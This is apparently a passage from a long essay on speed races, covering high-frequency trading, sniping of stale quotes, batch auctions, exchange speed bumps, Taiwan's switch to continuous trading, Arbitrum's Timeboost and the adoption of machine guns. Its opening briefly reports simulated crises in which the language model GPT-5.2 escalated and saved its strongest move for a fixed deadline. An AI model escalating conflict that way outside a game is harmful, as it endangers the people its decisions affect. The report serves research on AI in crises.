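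Fixed deadlines nevertheless had a similar effect in the auctions and the simulated crises. They encouraged players to save their strongest move until nobody could answer it, whether the players were bidders risking a little money or the language model GPT-5.2 risking a fictional country. Only the auction experiments tested a remedy. Payne's deadlines never moved, so it remains unknown whether GPT-5.2 would have held back if each attack had given the other side extra turns.

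In both kinds of experiment, behaviour also depended heavily on what the rules rewarded. Traders bought less speed when arriving first earned less, and the language models escalated in a game where the more aggressive side gained territory. The experimenters imposed these rules, and none of the traders or models could propose a different one, whereas states would have to agree on a rule before it could restrain them.

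These market and crisis experiments also did not test what happens once one side is permanently faster. Every trader in a group could buy the same speed, and both sides in Payne's games acted at the same time. An experimenter could give one player a permanent advantage in reaction time and let both decide whether to keep buying more speed. That would show whether the slower player gives up, gambles or offers a deal, and whether the faster one ever agrees to slow down.

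## High-frequency trading: how large the race is and why it persists

High-frequency traders use their own money and very fast computers to earn small margins on huge numbers of trades. According to Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO*, banks and brokers began putting their trading programs inside the exchanges' data centres around 2006, so that orders had less distance to travel. The race that followed is the best-measured speed race, because exchanges record it to the billionth of a second.

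### How a firm snipes a stale quote

An exchange that trades continuously keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices, and its computer processes the messages about each stock one at a time. Even if a million messages about one stock arrived at exactly the same moment, the computer would have to put them in a queue, so one trader would still be first (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*).

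*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied the consequences using a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move almost together over a day, an hour or a minute, but over a thousandth of a second the correlation is close to zero, because each has its own order book and neither price can adjust instantly to a change in the other.

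On 9 August 2011, at 1:51:39.590 pm in Chicago, the future jumped by about 2.5 index points, the equivalent of 25 cents on a share of the fund. The fund's price had not yet moved. In the account that Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) gave in an earlier draft, such a moment sets off a race:

1. A market maker in New York is still offering to sell the fund at the old price. The jump has made that quote stale.
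2. The market maker sees the jump and sends a message to cancel the quote.
3. Several other firms see the same jump and send orders to buy at the old price.
4. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. If it is a buying order, that firm gets the shares cheaply, the market maker learns that it cancelled too late, and the other buyers get nothing.

The market maker has the same information as its rivals and may have equally good equipment, but it is one firm against many. With five equally fast rivals, it loses the race five times out of six.

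### Why the prize doesn't shrink

A market maker that expects such losses charges for them by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Budish and colleagues worked out how wide the gap has to be. Suppose that i investors arrive each minute to trade one share, that the share's value jumps j times a minute by an amount J, and that a market maker quotes h above and below the value. Snipers can then take up to j(J − h) a minute. Firms can choose either role, so quoting has to pay as well as sniping. This is the case when

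ih = j(J − h)

In other words, what investors pay through the gap equals what the races are worth. (The full model allows jumps of different sizes.)

In an invented example, nine investors arrive each minute, and the price jumps by 10 cents once a minute. The equation gives h = 1 cent, so investors pay 9 cents a minute in total. If six equally fast firms compete, each sniper collects a sixth of the 9-cent prize, or 1.5 cents. The market maker collects 9 cents from investors and loses 7.5 to snipers, so it also keeps 1.5. The table shows each firm's profit in cents a minute if fast equipment costs 1.4 cents a minute.

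| Firms that pay for speed | Profit of a fast firm | Profit of a slow firm |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.1 | – |
| Five | 0.4 | 0 |
| One | 7.6 | 0 |
| None | – | 1.5 |

The firms are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the traders in the laboratory markets. Entry stops at six firms because a seventh would lose money. At that point, the firms are spending 8.4 of the 9 cents on speed.

Investors, who pay for the race, would gain nothing if the six firms agreed to stay slow. Quotes would still go stale, somebody would still arrive first, and h would still be 1 cent. The firms would keep the money they now spend on equipment.

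Reaction time does not appear in the equation, so the prize stays the same however fast everyone gets. Trading data from 2005 to 2011 fit this. Budish and colleagues found that the typical opportunity between the future and the fund lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility. This one pair of investments was worth about $75 million a year to whoever was fastest.

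Firms spent heavily to be fastest. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. It cost an estimated $300 million. By 2013 microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds. Light needs about 8, so there was hardly any time left to save on that route.

Profits do not stay steady in all kinds of fast trading. *A Truckload of Satoshis*, a 2026 study of arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges, measured the delay between the first and second trades of each arbitrage sequence. On the exchange Binance, the delay for most sequences of one common type fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to less than 10, and profits per sequence also fell. In this type, the trader posts one of the orders and waits for someone to accept it, so rivals can compete on price as well as speed. That may be why competition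 reduced the profits.

### Why a batch auction turns speed into price

Budish and colleagues proposed holding a batch auction every tenth of a second. This changes the race in two ways.

When orders are processed in batches, being slightly faster rarely matters, as in the laboratory markets. With one batch every 100 milliseconds, a firm that is one millisecond faster than another has an advantage only 1 percent of the time.

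Even when a slow trader's offer is out of date, a batch auction makes the fast firms outbid each other for it. Suppose the slow trader is still offering to sell at $100.01 when the share has become worth $100.10. In a continuous market, the first firm to arrive pays $100.01. In a batch auction, a firm that bids $100.01 loses to one that bids $100.02, and so on until the price is close to $100.10. The slow trader then sells at about the right price, which leaves the fast firms little or no profit from the outdated offer.

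Slowing traders down in other ways can backfire. Budish (2015), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, warns that requiring quotes to stay in place for a minimum time would probably make sniping worse, because market makers could not cancel outdated quotes. He also lists drawbacks of batch auctions, which make investors wait for the end of each interval and may have unforeseen effects.

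### Counting races in London

For years nobody could say how common sniping was, because ordinary market data show only the trades and quotes that succeed, so a race looks like a single trade. Aquilina and colleagues saw that the exchange also sends a failure message to each firm that tries to snipe or cancel and arrives too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies. The data cover 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

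Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and another failed. Among the 100 largest companies, they found 537 races a day per stock, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4 percent of races, the winner arrived slightly after the loser, and small random delays inside the exchange put it ahead.

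Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume. An average race was worth only £2, and about a fifth of them lost money when measured a second later. But together they amount to a charge of roughly 0.005 percent on trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the spread they pay, by 17 percent.

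"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races in share trading are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. This figure is less certain than the London ones because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's. The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It excludes currencies, government bonds and futures.

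Six firms won 82 percent of the races and also lost 87 percent, so they were mostly racing each other. None of them could drive the others out the way the leader does in the 1983 patent-race model, because a firm that lost one race could win the next a minute later.

Slower firms did not disappear either, so one side's lead in speed changed who sniped whom but did not end the race. Measured by value traded, participants outside the top six posted 58 percent of the quotes that racers hit but made only 20 percent of the hits. In the invented example, a slow market maker loses all 9 cents to snipers but gets 9 cents from investors, so it breaks even and can survive as long as investors cover its losses.

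### From microseconds to nanoseconds

No public data since then show the losers as clearly. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found trades on the Chicago futures exchange CME within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but the exchange's processing could also bunch trades together, and the public data cannot separate the two. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) points out that such data understate competition because they show only the winners. According to *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025), blockchains are an exception because anyone can see the failed attempts.

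Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) pass between the company's derivatives exchange, Eurex, sending out news of a trade and receiving an order in response. In the most active products, about ten firms respond in less than 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own equipment adds less than 43 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 13 metres. To keep the contest fair, Eurex makes its cables equal in length to within 35 centimetres.

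Some firms begin to respond to an exchange's message before they have read all of it. In a message from Eurex, the price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the first bit. A firm may start sending an order when the first bit arrives, read the rest while it is sending, and then either let the order through or redirect it to an address where the exchange discards it. Eurex introduced that address in 2020 because unwanted orders were clogging its system.

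The French firm Mosaic Finance says some rivals went further and sent millions of malformed fragments a second to hold their place. It puts the advantage at about 3.2 nanoseconds, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding Over a Way To Save 3.2 Billionths*. "An arms race is OK, but you must use legal weapons," said Mosaic's founder, Hugues Morin. The firm was near insolvency when it took its complaint to court, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by "corrupted" messages as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex called the claims baseless. It later changed how it counts traffic, which sources in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* described as effectively a ban on the technique.

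### What people handed over to machines

As recently as the 1990s, people on trading floors handled most financial trades. Machines now handle the individual trades, but people still design the programs, limit what the programs may buy and sell, and can shut them down.

The fastest machines make very simple decisions. *Nanosecond Microstructure* (Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp) describes chips that cannot run complex algorithms and apply rules such as "if the price passes this level, buy". Firms that want more sophisticated predictions use software, which takes microseconds. Checking for errors also takes time, and Budish and colleagues argued in their 2013 draft that continuous trading therefore rewards firms for using less robust code.

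The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how control can fail. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report published that September by the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading firms bought some of the futures and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

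In 14 seconds, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic five-second pause stopped the slide after the futures price had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. In the wider market, over 20,000 trades were made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. Each program was following its instructions, and the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another, which is what k stands for in the delegation game.

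On 1 August 2012 one firm, Knight Capital, began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers, where old code became active again. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million. Staff were able to intervene but did not know what was wrong. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too.

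Neither accident began with sniping, so both are better evidence about automation than about the race for microseconds. Knight's staff could interrupt their machines, as people can under supervised automation, but the firm lost about $10 million a minute while they worked out how.

### Cheaper trading and a wasteful race

Defenders of automated trading point out that it made trading cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues, which found that automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from people to computers lowered trading costs, but add that most of the drop seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

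Budish and colleagues claim that investors pay more than they need to, not that they pay more than they did before trading was automated. A batch auction would keep the trading programs but remove most of the reward for making them faster. The benefits of automation are therefore a weak argument for keeping the race, though a good one against bringing back human traders.

### Why exchanges keep the race going

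Exchanges could change the rules, but they profit from the current ones. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) reports that American stock exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they charge about a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade. They make their money by selling fast connections and data, which bring in more than $1 billion a year.

Budish, Lee and Shim modelled what would happen if one exchange switched to batch auctions. It would attract traders and make a profit, but its rivals could copy it. Once several exchanges used batch auctions, competition would push their profits to zero and nobody would pay for speed any more. Exchanges that foresee this may all prefer not to switch. In this prisoner's dilemma, the exchanges' restraint towards each other harms the public because it keeps the speed race going.

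The people who lose from the race also have little reason to fight it, because an ordinary saver loses only pennies on each trade, while a few firms and exchanges share billions of dollars. Budish thinks an order from a regulator would certainly end sniping, but a smaller intervention might be enough if it persuaded one exchange to go first.

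## What happened when markets changed their rules on speed

Since 2015 a few exchanges have slowed traders down, a large one in Taiwan has let them go faster, and a blockchain has begun to auction head starts. Economists treat these changes as natural experiments, because comparing trading before and after can show what a rule does. The comparison is more convincing if it includes a similar market that kept its old rule, which helps separate the rule's effect from the effects of other events at the time.

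### Delaying every order

The American stock exchange IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. On its own, this speed bump would protect nobody, because it delays a market maker's cancellation as long as a sniper's order. Delaying everyone equally also made no difference in the laboratory.

The coil matters because IEX's own news from other exchanges bypasses it. The American appeals judge Rosenbaum (2026), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, describes what happens when a price changes elsewhere:

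1. The news travels between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, which takes 185 to 341 microseconds.
2. The fastest traders send orders to IEX to trade at the old price, and these orders enter the coil.
3. IEX's software notices that prices elsewhere are moving, and it cancels or reprices the quotes that are about to go stale.
4. The orders leave the coil, often too late to find a stale quote.

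A market maker on IEX therefore gets protection without buying a fast connection of its own.

The SEC approved IEX as a stock exchange in 2016. In 2020 it let IEX protect publicly displayed quotes as well as hidden orders. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the second approval in court and lost in 2022. IEX presented evidence in that case that 24 percent of its trading took place in the 0.007 percent of the day when its software detected stale prices. That is less than two seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour session. This concentration is strong evidence of sniping, but it does not measure how much the repricing has reduced sniping.

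IEX handles only about 3 percent of American share trading. A firm that can no longer snipe quotes there still has a reason to buy the fastest connections to the other exchanges, so the delay protects some quotes but does not end the race.

WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reported that the New York Stock Exchange had opposed IEX's application and then copied its delay. From 24 July 2017, its smaller sister exchange, NYSE American, delayed all orders and its own price data by 350 microseconds. According to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017), this meant that resting orders that automatically follow the market price had time to adjust.

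The exchange dropped the delay in November 2019. NYSE (2019) reported that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices had been 40 percent wider under the delay than in the first half of 2017, and that 57 percent fewer shares were available at those prices. But NYSE did not compare these figures with a market that had no delay. It also blamed the lack of human market makers, whom it planned to bring back to the trading floor. Since the delay was meant to protect hidden orders, there was little reason to expect the visible quotes to improve.

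In *The Effect of NYSE American's Latency Delay on Informed Trading*, Morris (2023) compared trading in 45 stocks on NYSE American and on Nasdaq, which had no such delay, from May to August 2017. The estimated probability that a trade came from someone with better information fell on NYSE American. This suggests that the delay may have protected the orders it was meant to protect, but the data cover only its first few weeks.

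### Delaying only some orders

In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for orders that would trade immediately against an existing quote. Market makers could pay a higher fee to enter and cancel their quotes without the delay. The derivatives exchange Eurex has used a similar one-sided delay for some of its options since 2019.

A one-sided delay gives market makers time to cancel, but they have to notice the danger themselves. Suppose an investor buys a large block of shares by sending orders to several Canadian exchanges at once. The orders trade immediately everywhere except at Alpha. A fast market maker sees those trades and cancels its Alpha quotes before the delayed order gets through. A small order that Alpha can fill alone gives no such warning. Market makers on Alpha can serve the small, harmless orders and avoid the large ones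 that move prices, which leaves more of the risk to market makers elsewhere.

*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha earned more, at the expense of other market makers and the quality of the whole Canadian market. The harm was concentrated in stocks where market makers already faced the greatest risk from better-informed traders. Speed was still profitable under this rule, but the traders who now profited from it were those who could cancel orders within a few milliseconds.

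Other researchers disagree about the harm. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* cites a 2018 study by Anderson, Andrews and three others that found the delay had no direct effect on the gap between buying and selling prices. Alpha also changed its fees and set minimum order sizes, and Greenwich Associates point out that nobody could separate the effect of the delay from the effects of these changes. When the Canadian regulator published its own findings, an executive of Alpha's owner told Markets Media that they put to rest "some of the suspect findings of previous studies".

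Alpha had about 5.4 percent of Canadian trading at the time, and another exchange with a delay had 4.1 percent. The executive expected little further growth. In 2023 Alpha replaced its random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023).

### Taiwan ends its batch auctions

Until March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange held a batch auction about every five seconds. On 23 March it switched to continuous trading, after nearly ten years of study, according to The Taiwan Monthly. Budish and colleagues propose the opposite change. If they are right, sniping should have increased.

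Taiwan switched to continuous trading at the start of the pandemic, when trading changed everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) therefore matched 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar ones in South Korea, which had comparable outbreaks and policies, and compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020.

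To detect sniping, they measured how far prices moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade. This loss rose by 36 percent relative to the Korean stocks. Other costs and profits of market making fell by 11 percent, perhaps because market makers could now sell unwanted shares at any moment instead of every five seconds. The increase outweighed the fall, so investors' trading costs rose by 5 percent overall. For the least-traded third of the stocks, the two effects cancelled out.

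Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong as the comparison and reached the opposite verdict.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three months before and after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and after |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Up 13.3% | Narrower |
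| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices | More than doubled across the five best prices |

Both could be right about the shares on offer, since more may have been waiting a little further from the best price. The other figures from Citadel Securities are weaker than they look. The 15 percent is the difference between volume growth of 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong. Relative to Hong Kong's volume, Taiwan's rose by 8 or 9 percent. Taiwan's volatility fell by only 5.5 percent. The rest of the 18 percent comes from a rise in Hong Kong's volatility, which the analysis assumes Taiwan would otherwise have shared.

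Batch auctions have no publicly quoted gap between buying and selling prices, so both studies had to estimate it. Indriawan and colleagues used the best orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities, a fast trading firm with an interest in the outcome, inferred it from how much prices moved in two minutes, which also depends on the news. The study that used Korean stocks is the better evidence on sniping, and it supports Budish and colleagues.

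Taiwan's experience does not show what a switch to batches would do in New York or London. Its auctions were 50 times longer than the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues proposed, so waiting was a greater burden for everyone. Sniping was probably also less attractive in Taiwan, which taxes share sales at 0.3 percent. Lin's *Regulatory Trends of High-Frequency Trading in International Markets* notes that Taiwan also has less high-frequency trading than Europe or America.

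The time between auctions also matters. Between 2010 and 2014 the exchange had shortened it from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved. The interval can evidently be too long, even if ending auctions altogether brings sniping back.

Taiwan still batches odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit and popular with small investors. In May 2026 the exchange's chairman told the Taipei Times (2026) that the exchange was considering a cycle shorter than five seconds for these orders too.

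### The edge of the batch and the market next door

An exchange can bring the race back if it gives in to pressure to shorten its batches. A one-millisecond advantage rarely matters when batches last 100 milliseconds, but when they last two milliseconds, it determines who gets into a batch half the time.

Traders can also start competing on order size instead of speed. When several traders offer the same price in a batch, the exchange needs a way to divide the shares among them. Citadel Securities points out that dividing them in proportion to order size gives traders a reason to submit larger orders than they want.

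Fragmentation is a harder problem, because American trading is spread over many exchanges, while Taiwan's was concentrated on one. Investors who dislike waiting can use a continuous exchange, and those who fear snipers can use the batch exchange. Indriawan and colleagues warn that this sorting could distort comparisons by making the batch exchange look better simply because it attracted different customers.

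In 2021 Cboe became the only American exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions for shares, on a small exchange called BYX. It planned to keep continuous trading alongside the auctions, so traders could still compete on speed, even on BYX.

### Halts stop a crash and leave the race in place

In the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause stopped the slide in futures, and regulators afterwards relied more on automatic halts. American rules now pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened on four days in March 2020. Lin lists such halts among the main responses to fast trading around the world, along with limits on the flow of orders and compulsory testing of trading programs.

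A trading halt gives people time to find out what their machines are doing, time that Knight Capital's staff did not have in 2012. But when trading resumes, the first order to reach a stale quote still gets the trade, so firms have as much reason to be fast as before.

The prospect of a halt can even start a rush. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if they fell 7 percent. Three days later the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Investors may have hurried to sell before trading stopped, much as bidders in an auction with a fixed deadline wait until the last seconds to bid. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the rule, so the episode shows only that a halt can fail to calm a market.

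### Selling the head start

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain faster and more cheaply than Ethereum itself. A single computer, the sequencer, sets the order of transactions. It used to process them in the order they arrived. Random delays in transit made a faster connection less useful than on a stock exchange, so traders competing for the same opportunity sent many copies of one order, hoping one would arrive first.

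On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start every minute. Traders submit secret bids. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and gets sole use of a fast lane for the next minute, while the sequencer holds everyone else's transactions for 200 milliseconds.

*Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* compares Arbitrum with four similar networks over the two months before and after Arbitrum introduced its auction. Relative to the other networks, Arbitrum's duplicate transactions fell by 0.7 standard deviations, and its revenue from failed duplicates and auctions rose by about as much. The auction therefore turned part of the spending on the race into income for the network. A separate comparison within Arbitrum implies that duplicates fell by 36 to 44 percent.

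Later measurements are less encouraging. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, analysed 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a reseller called Kairos won 99.74 percent of them. About 30 percent of transactions in the fast lane failed. Failures across the whole network fell only slightly, from 13.8 percent of transactions to 12.6 percent. The winners used the fast lane in only about a tenth of blocks, the batches of transactions that the network records four times a second.

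Having so few bidders made the auction fragile, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. In mid-February 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding and began to rent access from Kairos, which charges for each transaction instead of for a whole minute. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi found in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) that the price paid fell from 62.7 percent of the highest bid to 14.8 percent. The traders' estimated profits hardly changed. If Kairos had mainly helped by giving access to whoever could use it best, total profits should have risen. Mamageishvili, who works for the company that develops Arbitrum, and his co-authors therefore think weaker competition better explains the fall in price. They do not claim that the firms made an explicit agreement.

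Arbitrum responded on 18 February by sharply raising the auction's minimum price. For a time nobody would pay it, and a week later Arbitrum lowered it. Arbitrum could set the auction's rules, but it could not make two firms bid against each other.

Reselling also brought back some of the race. Kairos normally collects orders for about a tenth of a second and tests them before sending them on. For the two big trading firms, it runs a separate channel that skips the test to save time. According to Messias and Ferreira Torres, 40.8 percent of the transactions Kairos sent through the fast lane failed, compared with 32.1 percent of Wintermute's own. They found cases in which Kairos had forwarded several orders for the same opportunity and only the first succeeded.

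### Why exchanges rarely volunteer

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges are reluctant to change their rules because they would lose the income they earn from selling speed once rivals copied the first exchange to switch.

Whether an exchange gains from switching to batch auctions depends on how soon a rival copies it. Suppose, for illustration, that two exchanges each earn $5 million a year from selling speed. If one switches, it earns $12 million a year until the other copies it, after which neither earns anything. At 10 percent interest, $5 million a year forever is worth $50 million today, while two years as the only batch exchange are worth about $22 million and six years about $54 million. An exchange that expects to be copied within five years therefore does better not to switch, provided it thinks its rival won't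 switch either.

A newcomer with no speed business to lose would start a batch exchange for the $22 million, if that covered the cost of starting one. This fits the American case, where the newcomer IEX introduced the delay and NYSE copied it only after arguing against it. The example also suggests that a regulator could make it worthwhile for an established exchange to go first by stopping others from copying the first batch exchange for six years.

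Taiwan's experience points to a second motive for exchanges. Trading volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, and Indriawan and colleagues suggest that snipers' trades account for the increase. An exchange that charges by volume earns more from sniping even if it sells no fast connections.

Auctioning priority might weaken this resistance, because the exchange would collect money that traders now spend on speed. Arbitrum's first two months of auctions supported this idea, but its revenue after February 2026 shows that an exchange could not rely on the money if only two or three firms were willing to bid.

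### How far one operator's rule reaches

The SEC has helped IEX's delay survive among faster exchanges. When it approved IEX in 2016, it required other trading venues to honour quotes that are subject to a small delay, as Markets Media reported. Without that requirement, brokers could have ignored IEX's prices. The requirement may not last, because the SEC has proposed scrapping the rule against trading shares at worse prices than those on offer elsewhere, and invited comments until 17 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Review Time for IEX Options Trading Launch*.

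In September 2025 the SEC approved a new IEX exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. American exchanges list about 1.5 million of them, and one change in a share's price can make thousands of quotes stale. One market maker reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Investors cannot avoid the problem by trading elsewhere, because options trade only on exchanges.

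Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of American trading in options on shares, asked a court to overturn the approval, but the court refused on 29 May 2026. In Rosenbaum's ruling, the court considered only whether the SEC had enough evidence to act reasonably, a standard it called "exceedingly deferential", and not whether the delay works. IEX told the SEC that it planned to start trading options on 2 October 2026.

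These decisions allow an exchange to slow traders down but do not require others to follow. The main difference between the American and Taiwanese cases is that one exchange ran Taiwan's market, so its batch auctions reduced the reward for speed almost everywhere in that market. IEX's repricing reduces the reward only on IEX, and firms keep racing elsewhere. Alpha's one-sided delay moved the advantage to fast market makers, and Timeboost replaced some of the racing with payments for as long as its biggest customers bid against each other.

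These limits were possible because each market was centrally controlled. Traders did not have to agree to them, and none could cheat by reaching the exchange's computer sooner than the rules allowed. The same control also made the limits easy to remove. Taiwan's exchange ended its auctions and NYSE American ended its delay without needing the consent of the traders those rules had protected.

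## Machine guns and radar

Unlike traders on an exchange, armies answer to nobody who could limit their speed. The machine gun and radar show how rivals acted without such a limit. The machine gun let soldiers shoot faster. Radar first gave commanders more time to decide, and later let machines aim guns faster than people could.

### From the Gatling to the Maxim

Richard Gatling designed his gun in Indianapolis in the summer of 1861, less than three months after the American Civil War began. *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (American Society of Arms Collectors, 1991) quotes his hope that rapid fire would "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" and make large armies mostly unnecessary. A soldier turned a crank, which rotated a ring of barrels and loaded, fired and emptied each one in turn.

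In 1884 Hiram Maxim, an American working in London, built a gun that used the recoil from each shot, instead of a hand crank, to eject the empty cartridge and load the next one. Invention & Technology's *The Man Behind The Killing Machine* describes a contest in front of the Austrian emperor, Franz Joseph, in which a hand-cranked gun fired 180 shots a minute. Maxim then fired 330 in half a minute, tracing the emperor's initials on a target a hundred yards away. The British Army expected a trained rifleman to fire 15 aimed shots a minute, so a Maxim firing as fast as it did in the contest fired as many bullets as 44 riflemen.

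Weapons and Warfare explains that the Maxim gun fired for as long as the gunner pressed the trigger and the ammunition belt lasted. The gun automated loading and firing, but a person still chose the target, decided when to start and could stop at any moment by letting go. Its history is therefore evidence of how armies respond to a rival's faster weapon, but not of how they respond to a rival that has delegated decisions to machines.

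### Why some armies waited

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942) reports that the US Army bought no Gatlings during the Civil War, although state troops bought many and salesmen demonstrated the gun on battlefields. The Maxim also spread slowly. Britain adopted a version in 1891 and Germany in 1899, and nearly twenty years passed between the first demonstrations and adoption by all armies, according to the Museum of Technology's *Hiram Maxim*.

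Armies that expected no well-armed opponent had little reason to hurry to adopt machine guns. The United States tested a Maxim successfully in 1888 and then did nothing. Osprey Publishing's *The Strange Early History of American Machine Guns* explains that the gun was too heavy for the Army's campaigns against Native Americans, and that the country expected no European-style war. The gun's value became much harder to dismiss after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, a war between two modern armies in which Russian Maxims repeatedly cut down charging Japanese infantry while foreign observers watched. By 1908, when the Maxim had been on sale for two decades, every German infantry regiment had its own machine guns.

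In *The Social History of the Machine Gun* (1975), the historian John Ellis attributed much of the delay to the outlook of European officers, most of whom came from landowning families and believed that courage and the charge decided battles. His evidence for this may be weaker than his account suggests. One reader, writing from memory in a 2006 discussion of the book on the Great War Forum, said that Ellis had relied more on polemical books than on documents from the time.

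David Armstrong's *Bullets and Bureaucrats* (1982), a history of the machine gun in the US Army, describes more practical failures. According to Forgotten Weapons' *Book Review*, the Army treated its machine guns as a kind of artillery. It stored them carefully to prevent wear and issued almost no ammunition for practice, so nobody learned to use them well. It then chose a lighter gun, the Benet-Mercie, after a brief trial, and realised only later that this gun was less accurate and slower-firing than the Maxim.

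France had made a similar mistake in 1870. It kept its multi-barrelled *mitrailleuse* so secret that few soldiers had trained with it, and used it like a cannon against Prussian artillery that could hit it from farther away. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that in most military revolutions, a head start in technology gives little advantage to an army that does not know how to use it.

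A few enthusiasts worked out how to use machine guns well. *The Development of Machine Gun* (Kenny, 2024) credits the American officer John Henry Parker, who used them in the Spanish-American War of 1898. The British officer R.V.K. Applin took up Parker's ideas in 1910, and the Allied armies adopted those ideas during the First World War.

### One side with machine guns, then both

European armies had their greatest advantage against opponents without machine guns. In the First Matabele War of 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, 700 soldiers with five Maxim machine guns held off 5,000 warriors, according to The National Interest's *Automatic Weapons Revolutionized Colonial Warfare*. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with 52 Maxims had fewer than 50 deaths, while its opponents had about 12,000. The British side also had modern artillery and rifles, so the Maxims explain only part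 of the difference.

This advantage lasted for decades because the losers could not make the guns and rarely managed to buy them. It hardly existed between industrial powers. Both sides had Maxims in the Boer War of 1899–1902. In August 1914, British and German infantry both had two machine guns per battalion.

When both sides had machine guns, the defender gained most. Attackers walking across 200 metres of open ground at 50 metres a minute would be in view for four minutes, in which one Maxim firing 600 rounds a minute could in theory fire 2,400 bullets at them. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British Army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, most of them from machine guns and artillery.

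Both armies then acquired far more machine guns. A British division had 24 in 1914 and about 400 in 1918, most of them light enough for one soldier to carry. But attackers did not regain the ability to advance by firing faster than the defenders. They found ways to make the defenders' fire matter less:

- Soldiers dug trenches, which protected them from bullets but left them facing each other in a stalemate.
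- Artillery laid a "creeping barrage", a line of explosions that moved forward just ahead of the infantry, so that enemy gunners had to stay under cover.
- From September 1916 Britain used tanks, whose armour stopped machine-gun bullets.
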